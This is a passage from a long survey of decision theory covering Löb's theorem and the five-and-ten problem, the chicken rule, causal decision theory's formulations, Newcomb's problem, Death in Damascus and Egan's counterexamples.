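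Löb's proof uses a sentence L constructed to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then P". It can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof, so it can prove P. We assumed that the provability of P implies P, so P holds. This establishes "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. Since the system can carry out this reasoning, L is provable, and therefore so is P.

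Löb's theorem requires a *proof* of "if P is provable, then P", not just the truth of that conditional. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* shows how overlooking the difference leads to a "proof" that 2 = 1. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), the institute's researchers often cite the theorem because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

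Let B be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)", and let the searcher go through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of B.

1. Suppose B is provable. The searcher will find a proof of it and pass this to the agent.
2. The agent confirms that the proof is valid. Since B gives $5 a higher utility than $10, the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent's utility is then 5, so the first half of B is true. The second half is also true, because its "if" clause is false.
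4. So if B is provable, B is true. The first three steps use only the programs' source code, so the formal system can prove this conditional itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove B.
6. The searcher therefore finds a proof of B, and the agent takes the $5.

The second half of Slepnev's own sentence is slightly weaker, saying only that any other act has a utility of at most 5, but the reasoning is the same. Every theorem in that reasoning is true. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true only because the agent does not take the $10, which it doesn't do because it has proved this sentence.

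*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such a program isn't looking for the best act, because someone has hard-coded it to look for one arbitrary statement. This is a fair objection to the example, because if the searcher might first find the proof that $10 yields $10, the provability of B no longer implies that the agent takes the $5. But Slepnev argues that a designer could build a bad searcher by accident. Suppose world() performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof must now work through that calculation, while the misleading one can skip it and stay about as short as before. A searcher that looks first at acts likely to have short proofs may then find the misleading proof first.

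Löb's theorem can also work in an agent's favour. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose two such programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will, and defect otherwise. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both do. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, so they cooperate. Their source code need not be identical, and neither will cooperate with an opponent that defects. The logic is the same as in the five-and-ten problem, but here the sentence that the programs make true benefits them.

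### The chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, had already published the standard repair, which he and Vladimir Nesov devised. It gives the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. With this device, the agent can find out whether a sentence has a proof of any length. It then follows three steps:

1. If the formal system proves A ≠ *a* for some act *a*, perform *a* immediately.
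2. Otherwise, find for each act *a* a utility *u* such that the system proves A = *a* → U = *u*. If some act has no such utility, give up.
3. Perform the act with the highest *u*.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", hence the name "chicken rule". Suppose the system could prove that taking the $10 yields 0. It can also prove from the code of world() that taking the $10 yields 10. Since U cannot be both 0 and 10, the system can prove that the agent does not take the $10. The rule then makes the agent take it, so the system has proved something false. A sound system therefore can't prove that taking the $10 yields 0. It can prove only the genuine utilities, so the agent takes the $10. The same argument shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

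The rule also blocks the derivation of B at its second step. If B is provable, the agent now takes the $10 and receives $10, which makes B false. The system therefore can't prove "if B is provable, then B", and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The chicken rule resembles a requirement of evidential decision theory, which can compare acts only if each has a positive probability. The rule ensures that the agent never proves that it won't perform any of its available acts, so it can't prove what it will do, even though it is deterministic and has an oracle. An outside observer who assumes that the formal system is sound can work out that the agent takes the $10, but the system can't prove its own soundness. The rule is dangerous if a false axiom lets the agent prove that it will never do something disastrous, because the agent would then do it at once.

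Later versions avoid the rule. Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, restates the problem in provability logic, a modal logic for investigating what arithmetical theories can express about provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). In this logic, □*p* means "*p* is provable". Let *t* be the statement that the agent takes the $10. Fallenstein's agent takes the $10 exactly when it can prove that doing so yields 10, so *t* ↔ □(*t* → U = 10). Since U is 10 exactly when *t* is true, this reduces to *t* ↔ □(*t* → *t*). Any system can prove *t* → *t*, so *t* is true.

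Fallenstein also discusses Slepnev's more general version, in which the agent finds every provable conditional of this kind and acts on the one with the highest utility. If the system could prove that the agent does not perform some act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best possible outcome. The agent would then perform that act or another that provably does as well, so it would lose nothing.

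These guarantees apply only when the agent is evaluating its own output. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, for a utility of 1, when Med would yield 2 and High would yield 3. An observer can prove that the program doesn't output Med, and hence that if it does, the utility is 3. An observer who uses the proof search to find the program's best option may therefore get Med.

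### Limited searches and probabilities

No real agent has a halting oracle. Versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length support much of the same reasoning about ordinary programs, if the length limits are large enough. But the limit an agent needs depends on its world, and Slepnev complains that the agent cannot derive it from the world program alone.

A limit on proof search can also disable the chicken rule. To prove that it will not take the $10, the agent has to combine the misleading theorem with the genuine one. If proving the genuine theorem requires a calculation too long for the limit, the agent can find the misleading theorem without proving that it will not take the $10. The rule then never applies, and the agent takes the $5.

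Proofs are also hard to find when outcomes depend on chance, so a practical agent would have to use probabilities. Misleading conditionals cause problems there too. In the discussion of Slepnev's first post, a reader imagined a world in which act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5. A perverse probability function assigns 99% to both "if A = 1, then U = 1" and "if A = 2, then U = 5". The agent therefore performs act 2 and receives 5, which makes both conditionals true. Rewarding the function for giving high probabilities to true statements would not correct the mistake.

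*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* identifies the same problem in agents based on logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated market. A trader in this market can bet that an act would turn out badly if the agent performed it. If the agent then avoids the act, the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet. One attempted remedy, the analogue of the chicken rule, is to have the agent occasionally act at random so that it gains some experience of every act.

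Random trials can mislead an agent in exactly the cases where decision theories disagree. If an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma usually defects and sometimes cooperates at random, its twin will probably defect when the agent cooperates, so cooperation will look like a mistake. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's oracle model raised this objection to a similar proposal. The trials would be informative only if the agent and its twin made their random choices together, which isn't realistic in a prisoner's dilemma.

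Another approach is to use a feature of the proofs to separate genuine conditionals from misleading ones. Perhaps a conditional is misleading if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" clause. Replies pointed out that someone could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a harder case, in which act 2 yields 5, while act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent performs act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 yields 10.

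Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems that the agent would receive 10 if it performed act 1. Yet one can prove that if it performs act 1, it receives 0. If the agent performed act 1, Peano arithmetic would prove that it did so and that act 1 pays 10. Peano arithmetic would therefore prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so act 1 would pay 0. This proof doesn't show that the "if" clause is false, and the chicken rule doesn't help, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the agent will not perform act 1. The conditional is true, but using it to answer "what would happen if I chose act 1?" implies that the consistency of arithmetic depends on what one agent does.

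### Intervening instead of proving

An intervention would avoid these results, because it removes from the model the program that produces the agent's actual output. Nothing the agent could have proved about that output can then contradict the supposition do(A = 10). In the five-and-ten problem, do(A = 10) gives a utility of 10 and do(A = 5) gives 5. In the arithmetic case, the intervention leaves the consistency of Peano arithmetic unchanged, so act 1 yields 10.

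*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a repair of this kind. For each act, the agent considers a copy of itself altered to perform that act as soon as it reaches the present decision. It then tries to prove which altered copy does best. Each copy does perform its act, so the agent no longer reasons from a false "if" clause. But if the alteration affects only one program, a twin in another room or a predictor's simulation still runs the original code. The agent then treats their outputs as fixed, so it defects against its twin and takes both boxes.

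To avoid this, the agent has to intervene on its computation wherever it occurs, as functional decision theory proposes. Defenders of the proof-based approach reply that someone first has to specify where it occurs. A reader asked Slepnev what his proof search added to the simpler method of replacing every call to agent() in the world program with a constant and seeing which constant gives the best result. He answered, "Admittedly, not much", but pointed out that a proof search would also detect a differently written program that provably returns the same value, which simple replacement would miss. Another participant argued that if one could already find every instance of the agent in the world, the hard part of the problem would be solved.

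Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about graphs over computations. They know of no general method for constructing such a graph from a detailed physical description of the world. The graph must show that two programs run the same algorithm even if they are in different programming languages or someone has deliberately disguised one of them. It must also include the right arrows for an opponent who copies the agent's choice 80% of the time, and for one who relies on an imperfect model of the agent.

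An advocate of graphs can answer that the proof-based agent also relies on something a person has to supply, since whoever wrote the world program for Newcomb's problem put a call to agent() in the predictor's line. But every decision theory needs a description of the problem, and a world program doesn't have to mark which of its parts depend on the agent's output, because the agent can discover this by proof. The proofs don't, however, distinguish these connections from conditionals that are true only because the agent doesn't take the action they describe. Soares and Fallenstein regard the proof-based version as more complete than the graphical one, but they doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalise counterfactual reasoning.

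## Causal decision theory: intervening on the act

Conditional probability and proof can both make an act look good or bad because of something the agent cannot influence. Causal decision theory (CDT) excludes such considerations by treating whatever the act does not affect as fixed. Its defenders hold that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis (1981) pointed out that Jeffrey's theory never mentions causation and so omits the idea that an agent should do whatever she believes is most likely to bring about good results.

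### Three formulations

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, put that thought into a formula. In their version, decision counterfactuals have the form "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would happen", which philosophers write as *a* □→ *o*. The agent weights each outcome by the probability that this sentence is true:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* □→ *o*) × U(*o*)

This formula differs from Jeffrey's only in the probability it uses. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent uses the probability that she would escape cancer *if she were to abstain* (0.5) instead of the probability that she escapes cancer given that she abstains (0.794).

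The formula requires a definite fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows why with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so the agent would lose either $99 or $100 by taking it. Suppose that no fact settles how the coin would land if she took the bet. Then "if I bet, I would lose $99" and "if I bet, I would lose $100" are both false and have probability zero. The formula therefore gives this terrible bet an expected utility of zero, the same as refusing it.

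Lewis's version avoids the problem. He divides the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*, each of which specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. She works out how good each act would be if a given hypothesis *K* were true, and then averages over the hypotheses:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) × V(*a*, *K*)

V(*a*, *K*) is the value that Jeffrey's formula gives to the act when the agent assumes *K*. A dependency hypothesis can include chances. For a fair coin, the relevant hypothesis gives heads and tails an even chance if she bets, so the bet is worth −$99.50 and she refuses it.

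When every act would have a definite outcome, the two formulas agree. Each *K* is then a list of Gibbard and Harper's conditionals, one for each act. The probability that *a* would lead to *o* is the total probability of the lists that contain *a* □→ *o*, so both formulas add up the same quantities in a different order. James Joyce relaxed the assumptions further, doubting that even the chances are always definite. If you had one more child than you ever will, he asked, what would be the chance of her becoming a dentist? Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Wlodek Rabinowicz, then an enthusiastic causalist, recalls in *Letters from Long Ago* that he found this attitude too ecumenical.

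The third formulation uses causal graphs. Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the dispute with evidentialists is misplaced. In their view it turns on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Both sides can then use Jeffrey's formula, and the causalist simply treats the act as an intervention. Judea Pearl endorsed the proposal, and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock developed it in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016). MacDermott and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as an expectation given an intervention on the act and everything the agent has observed, *x*:

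E(U | do(*a*), *x*)

The agent conditions on her observations and intervenes only on her act.

All three formulations concern what an agent can *influence*, which can differ from what she would cause. Gallow takes an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Someone who wants a window broken sees a rock flying towards it, certain to break it. If she throws her own rock, it will deflect the first one and break the window instead. Her throw would cause the breakage, and she would deserve the blame. But the window breaks whether or not she throws, so a causal decision theorist advises her to save her energy.

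### Why the past stays fixed

Gibbard and Harper's formula doesn't rule out one-boxing by itself. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is infallible and the agent has just taken both boxes and left with $1,000. Gallow notes that many people can hear each of these sentences as true:

- If she had taken one box, the predictor would have forecast it, and she would have won $1,000,000.
- If she had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing, and she would have won nothing.

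The first sentence is a *backtracking* counterfactual, because it revises the past to fit the act. An agent who used such sentences in the formula would take one box. Causal decision theorists therefore have to specify the other reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what it influences. Skyrms thought everyday conditionals were too ambiguous to rely on, so he defined his own to always work this way. The interventionist approach uses the graph to specify what stays fixed.

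*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) gives an example that suggests why an agent should deliberate in this way. A woman stands on the roof of a tall building with no safety net below. Her companion says that if she jumped, she would die. She answers that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net and she would survive. Both remarks are reasonable, and hers explains what would have to be true for someone like her to jump. But when deciding whether to jump, she should rely on her companion's remark, because jumping will not put a net there.

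A one-boxer can agree about the net but deny that the cases are parallel. The woman can see that there is no net, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot see into the opaque box, and taking only that box would be excellent evidence that it is full. The causalist has to show that being unable to see the contents makes no difference.

### What a friend would advise

Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. In Gibbard and Harper's version, *p* is the probability that she would get the million if she took one box. In Lewis's, it is the probability of the dependency hypothesis on which the box is full. An intervention on the act leaves it unchanged. The options are therefore worth:

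One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the agent doesn't need to know how *p* depends on the predictor's record or on her opinion of herself.

| Probability that the box is full | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
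| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The evidentialist compares $990,000 with $11,000, which are in different rows of this table. To the causalist, she is comparing one-boxing when the box is probably full with two-boxing when it is probably empty, as if she could choose the row.

Now suppose the opaque box has a glass back, and a friend standing behind it can see in. The friend wants the agent to win as much as possible, so whether she sees the million or an empty box, she hopes the agent will take both boxes. The agent can't hear her friend but already knows what the friend would advise. It is odd to reject the advice of someone who shares your aims and knows everything you know and more.

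Evidentialists can't dismiss the friend's advice as relying on causal decision theory. An evidentialist takes one box only because she doesn't know what the friend saw. If the friend told her, she would follow the advice whatever it was that the friend saw, just as she would take both boxes if the experimenters showed her the contents.

The evidentialist's best answer is still the predictor's record. The friend can reply, as causalists do, that this compares her with people whose boxes had different contents. She may insist that this is the right comparison for someone who doesn't know which group she belongs to. But she then has to defend a choice she knows she would reverse on learning which group she was in, whichever it was.

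### Is a choice an intervention?

The interventionist formulation has its own difficulty. In the technical sense, an intervention comes from outside the system the graph describes and is independent of the variable's usual causes, like the unforeseeable assignments in a randomised trial. But Newcomb's problem requires that the predictor can foresee the agent's own choice. Someone who calculates with do(one-boxing) seems to be working out how she would fare if an unforeseen experimenter forced her to one-box. A one-boxer can object that this is the wrong question, because nobody is going to force her.

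*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (Schwarz 2017) argues that appealing to the agent's freedom to choose either option confuses two senses of "intervening". The predictor may be fallible, for example, because it sees only imperfect signs of a disposition that fully determines the agent's choice. In that case, nothing outside the graph ever affects her choice, so no event in her world counts as an intervention on it, but she still has a decision to make. Schwarz adds that almost nobody thinks a robot's choices are outside the causal order, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program them.

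Alternatively, her disposition may usually determine her choice, while random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes reverse it. These fluctuations are independent of her disposition, so they technically count as interventions. But she doesn't control them, and they don't depend on her beliefs or desires. Conditioning on do(one-boxing) would then mean asking how good it would be if a muscle spasm made her take one box.

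Interventionists can reply that do(*a*) can be read as an instruction for calculating what depends on the act, rather than as an event. The agent can then use it while accepting that her choice has causes. Joyce has suggested something like this, treating the operation as a way of supposing an act. The reply works, but interventionists who make it must give up Glymour and Meek's idea that the two camps share a formula and differ only over which event to condition on.

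Reuben Stern raised a further problem for that idea, which Schwarz illustrates with numbers. Suppose an agent divides her confidence equally between two causal models. Each has a variable for her intervening to perform an act and another for a good outcome, and the intervention does not affect the outcome in either model. In model 1, the intervention and the outcome each have probability 0.9. In model 2, each has probability 0.1. Initially, the outcome has probability 0.5. If she conditions on the intervention, the probability of model 1 rises to 0.9, and that of the outcome to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She is certain that the act would not promote the outcome, yet the calculation counts the outcome in the act's favour. She is still managing the news, because her intervention is evidence about which model is true.

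Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, therefore combines interventions with Lewis's formula. The agent treats each causal model as a dependency hypothesis, works out the effects of the intervention within it, and weights the result by her probability for the model:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) × E(U | do(*a*), *K*)

Evidence the act provides about the models can no longer affect the result. Stern also hopes this will make Lewis's theory usable in everyday decisions, where nobody considers hypotheses that specify everything.

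Schwarz argues that the interventions in this formula are now redundant. By the time the agent chooses, the contents of the box are no longer a matter of chance, so she can describe Newcomb's problem with two causal models that share a graph. The predictor has certainly forecast one-boxing in one model and two-boxing in the other. Within each model, ordinary conditioning on the act leaves the contents unchanged, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. The agent never has to suppose that her choice comes from outside. The resulting theory is essentially that of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

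A causal decision theorist can therefore concede that choices aren't interventions and still take both boxes, but she hasn't yet given a one-boxer any reason to agree. She weights the two models by P(*K*) because she can't influence which is true, even though her choice would be strong evidence about it. The friend behind the box appealed to the same reason. Causal graphs make that reason easier to state, but they don't supply an argument for it.

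### If the past and the laws fix the act

Causal decision theorists want to hold fixed whatever the agent cannot influence, but this may be impossible if the laws of nature are deterministic. Suppose an agent in a deterministic world performs one act and wonders what would have happened if she had performed another. The laws and the initial state of the universe together guarantee the act she performed, so at least one of them would have had to be different for her to act otherwise.

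Lewis held that if an agent had acted otherwise, a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, would have occurred shortly before. Deleting the equation for an act from a causal graph is similar, because it overrides one law and leaves earlier events alone. The philosopher Cian Dorr keeps the laws and holds that the universe would have begun differently. On both views, something the agent doesn't seem able to influence depends on her choice.

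Ahmed turned this into an objection to CDT. In the two cases that Gallow adapts from him, an agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic must take one of two bets. The first case concerns miracles, and she is certain that none ever occurs. The second concerns the initial conditions of the universe, and she is certain she knows what they were.

| | No miracle / initial conditions as she believes | Miracle / different initial conditions |
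|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should surely take bet A, since she is certain that A will pay $10 and that B would pay $1. But on Lewis's view, had she chosen otherwise in the miracle case, a miracle would have occurred. So if she is going to take A, she will win $10, but she would have won $11 had she taken B. If she is going to take B, she will win $1, but she would have won nothing had she taken A. B does better either way, so CDT recommends B. The same reasoning gives the same result in the second case if, as Dorr thinks, the initial conditions would have been different.

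These cases are more awkward for causalists than Alice's bet on whether the past had caused her to choose as she did. In Alice's case, a causalist could say that the past is settled and that the first bet pays more whatever the past was. In these cases, the agent would make the sensible bet if she held the past and the laws fixed, but her theory of counterfactuals prevents her from doing so.

Some philosophers have responded by amending CDT. Joyce denies that these are genuine decisions. Dorr thinks the circumstances are so bizarre that our judgements about them are unreliable. Dorr's response has some force, since nobody knows the initial conditions of the universe, but an evidentialist might say the same about infallible predictors.

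### Gallow's answer and Schwarz's criticism

Gallow argues that if an agent had acted otherwise, neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. He gives up a principle that most theories of counterfactuals accept. According to this principle, if Q would have been true had she acted otherwise, and R would also have been true, then so would anything that Q and R together guarantee.

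His causal model of the miracle case has variables for the bet the agent takes, whether there is a miracle, and her winnings. Arrows run from the bet and the miracle to the winnings, and no arrow connects the bet to the miracle. Setting the bet to B therefore leaves the miracle variable at "none", so B pays $1 and the agent should take A. A similar model, with the initial conditions in place of the miracle, leads to the same choice in the other case.

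Anyone can draw a graph that produces the answer they want, so Gallow also needs a test of when a graph is correct. His test requires that every combination of values for the variables in an equation be possible, and that no cause in the equation influence another. The equation must also hold as its causes vary, in every situation similar enough to the actual one. The similar situations include some in which the agent performs the same act in a slightly different way. If any departure from actual history requires a miracle, some of these situations contain one. Taking bet A therefore doesn't guarantee that there is no miracle, so the bet does not determine whether one occurs.

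A model that included the bet, the laws and the initial conditions would fail the test. Unbroken laws and the actual initial conditions guarantee bet A, so not every combination of values is possible. Gallow can therefore say that the laws would have held, and that the initial conditions would have been the same, without having to say that both would have been true together.

Schwarz (2023) raises eleven objections in the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, one of which concerns similarity. Schwarz thinks the actual world is surely more similar to itself than any world with a miracle in it is, so Gallow must be using a technical notion of similarity that he hasn't explained. Gallow does motivate this notion with an example. Had Jesus not been born, the Defenestration of Prague in 1618 would not have happened, but his birth didn't guarantee it, since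 slight differences in the birth could have changed the following centuries. To get this right, a test for causal influence has to consider other ways the birth could have gone. Schwarz accepts that an equation should hold across different ways of realising an event, but doubts that this helps when the variable already describes the act so precisely that it could hardly have happened any other way.

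Another objection concerns combined bets. On Gallow's view, the agent should accept a bet that pays if there is no miracle and costs her money if there is one, and a similar bet on the initial conditions. Schwarz asks about a single bet that combines the payoffs of both. It seems she must accept this too, but Gallow has no model that covers it. In the comments below the post, Gallow replied that it can be rational to bet that a coin will not land heads, and to bet that it will not land tails, but not to bet that it will land neither way. This point applies to a bet that pays only if both conditions hold, but Schwarz's bet pays for each condition separately, so the reply doesn't seem to meet the objection.

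Schwarz also describes a model that appears to pass the test but leads to absurd advice. Suppose the laws contain a constant that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial conditions, the value 1 leads to a history in which a certain event happened and the agent refuses to bet that it didn't. The value 0 leads to a history in which the event never happened and she takes the bet. The model includes the initial conditions and the general form of the laws, but not the value of the constant. All combinations of its variables are possible. If we hold the initial conditions and the form of the laws fixed and set her choice to "bet", she wins. The model therefore implies that if she had bet against an event she knows happened, it would never have happened.

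Gallow conceded that a simplification in his paper had caused this problem. An earlier, stricter version of his theory also requires an equation to remain correct in the situations reached by varying the causes, which excludes the model. Schwarz finds this extra condition strange, because a world in which a miracle occurs may well have a different causal structure, and he sees no reason why our equations must hold there.

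Gallow thinks it is worth looking for a way to combine his partial models. Schwarz replied that finding one would undermine Gallow's proposal. A single model of the bet, the laws and the initial conditions would have to specify what happens to the laws and initial conditions when someone changes the bet. Either a law breaks, or the past changes, or the result is logically impossible. Philosophers have already defended each of these views, and Gallow's proposal was supposed to avoid all three.

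## Causal decision theory when the agent predicts itself

None of the formulas for CDT includes the probability that the agent will perform the act she is considering, and an intervention removes from the model everything that made the act likely or unlikely. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that an agent doesn't need these probabilities and shouldn't have them, a view Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

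### Predicting what one is deciding

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of this thesis. On the weak version, a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of zero or one. On the strong version, which Spohn and Levi defend, she gives them no probabilities at all. The thesis covers only the options she faces now, and Levi allows her to predict her later choices just as she predicts other people's.

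Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent has no use for probabilities of her own acts, because she will choose the act she likes best however likely she was to choose it. His second argument treats a probability as a betting rate, meaning the price an agent would pay for a bet divided by what the bet pays if she wins. Suppose she prefers one act to another by $4, and someone offers her, for $10, a bet that pays $15 if she performs the less attractive act. She can take the bet and perform that act, because the $5 she gains outweighs her $4 preference. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same odds, but its $2 gain is too small to change her mind. Because her willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the odds, she has no betting rate for her own act.

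Levi considers an agent who prefers act *a* to act *b*. If someone offers her a bet on *a*, she can accept it and then do *a*, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. Her betting rate for *a* is therefore 1, and she is certain that she will not do *b*. Levi holds that an act she is certain not to perform isn't an option for her. Only the best acts would then be options, so principles of rational choice would never rule out an option.

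Rabinowicz replies that willingness to do two things together does not imply willingness to do either one alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Likewise, an agent who isn't sure she will do *a* has reason not to pay as much for a bet on it as the bet would win. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that accepting the bet and doing *a* is a single option under her control, so such doubts do not arise.

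Rabinowicz had already granted that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for her options. He concluded that probabilities measure strength of belief but are not always betting rates, since an offer that changes a belief cannot measure it. That seems right. Levi's later position is milder than his slogan. He accepts that an agent can coherently have probabilities for her own options, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

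The dispute therefore comes down to whether an agent's beliefs about her own acts are useful. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save time by giving little thought to options she finds both unattractive and unlikely. He also asks why she should discard good evidence she had yesterday about her choice just because she has started to deliberate. Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), agrees that CDT doesn't force agents to predict their own acts, but he thinks that no plausible account of human agency can do without such beliefs. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts the main arguments for the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Liu and Price defend the thesis against him as a case of the "transparency" of a person's access to her own present state of mind. The idea is roughly that a deliberating agent answers "what will you do?" by making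 up her mind, not by examining evidence about herself.

CDT itself gives the agent a use for these probabilities when her act is evidence of a predictor's forecast. If she has a probability for an event *E*, and also knows how likely *E* is given that she performs an act and given that she doesn't, her probability for the act follows:

P(*act*) = [P(*E*) − P(*E* | not *act*)] / [P(*E* | *act*) − P(*E* | not *act*)]

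For example, an agent in Newcomb's problem who gives probability 0.3 to the opaque box being full must give probability (0.3 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.296, to taking one box. Spohn and Levi accept this connection and infer that she should have no probability for the forecast either. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the probability that the box is full. But in other cases the best act depends on that probability, so CDT's formula can't identify the best act without it.

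### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from a story that Gibbard and Harper turned into a decision problem. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death already knew they would meet there and is waiting for him.

In the decision problem, Death is a predictor who is never wrong. Yesterday he predicted which city the agent would be in and wrote it in his appointment book, and he will go there whatever she does. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. She values survival at $1,000,000, and the journey costs $1,000.

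| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Neither act dominates the other, so the agent needs a probability for Death's location. Let *s* be her probability that she will stay. Since Death never errs, *s* is also her probability that he will be in Damascus, and an intervention on her act leaves it unchanged:

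EU(stay) = (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000

EU(flee) = *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. If she is 90% sure that she will flee, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000. Whichever city she expects to choose, the other looks better.

An evidentialist avoids this trouble because she expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves $1,000. Functional decision theory also recommends staying. A causal decision theorist, however, thinks this reasoning treats the entry in the book as if it would change with the agent's decision.

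### Deliberating to a resting point

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey proposed that agents choose ratifiable acts, those that still look best once the agent is certain of performing them. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither act is, so the requirement alone rules out both.

Skyrms developed a more flexible approach in 1990, which Frank Arntzenius and Joyce later applied to cases like this one. Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe the steps in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An agent who begins with *s* = 0.9 calculates that fleeing is much better. This result is evidence that she will flee, because she knows that she tends to do what looks best. She therefore raises her probability of fleeing, and with it her probability that Death will be in Aleppo. She repeats the calculation with the updated probabilities until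 it gives her no further reason to change them.

Whether she reaches the resting point depends on how far she moves at each step. Suppose she measures the two expected utilities in millions of dollars and changes *s* by a quarter of the difference between them. Her probability of staying then falls from 0.9 to about 0.700, 0.600 and 0.550, halving its distance from the resting point each time. If she changed *s* by the whole difference, she would jump from 0.9 to 0.101 and back again forever. Causalists who use this model therefore assume she adjusts her beliefs gradually.

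She comes to rest where the two acts look equally good:

(1 − *s*) × $1,000,000 = *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This gives *s* = 1,001,000/2,000,000 = 0.5005. She is therefore 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee, and she calculates that each act is worth $499,500. Staying is slightly more likely because the journey seems worth its price only if Death is more likely to be in Damascus. Rabinowicz cites this feedback between inclination and belief as another use for act probabilities.

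The resting point fixes her beliefs, but she still has to choose a city. According to Soares and Levinstein, Joyce permits either act, while Arntzenius thinks CDT ultimately tells her only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein assume she decides with a mental coin weighted to match her probabilities. Death can foresee how the coin will land, so she dies whichever city she chooses, and just under half the time she also pays $1,000 for the journey.

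Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts that an agent can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret. He thinks rationality requires only that she maximise causal expected utility, using beliefs that reflect all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. On this view, the $499,500 measures what each city offers, given her uncertainty about where Death already plans to be, and is not a forecast of how she will fare. The critic objects that she has no real uncertainty about meeting him, and that her calculation leaves this out.

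### Egan's cases

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published counterexamples to CDT that don't need a predictor. In one, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. At the start she thinks it unlikely that she is one, and pressing the button wouldn't make her one, so CDT seems to tell her to press it.

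In a similar case, which Joyce discusses at length, an agent has a gun aimed at a despot, Alfred, and cares only about how her country will fare. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and all of them hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 because Alfred takes revenge, and not shooting 0.

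| The agent's state of mind | Probability of lesion | Expected utility of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Has not considered what she will do | 0.20 | 2 |
| Certain that she will shoot | 0.67 | −16.7 |
| Certain that she won't shoot | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| At the resting point | 0.25 | 0 |

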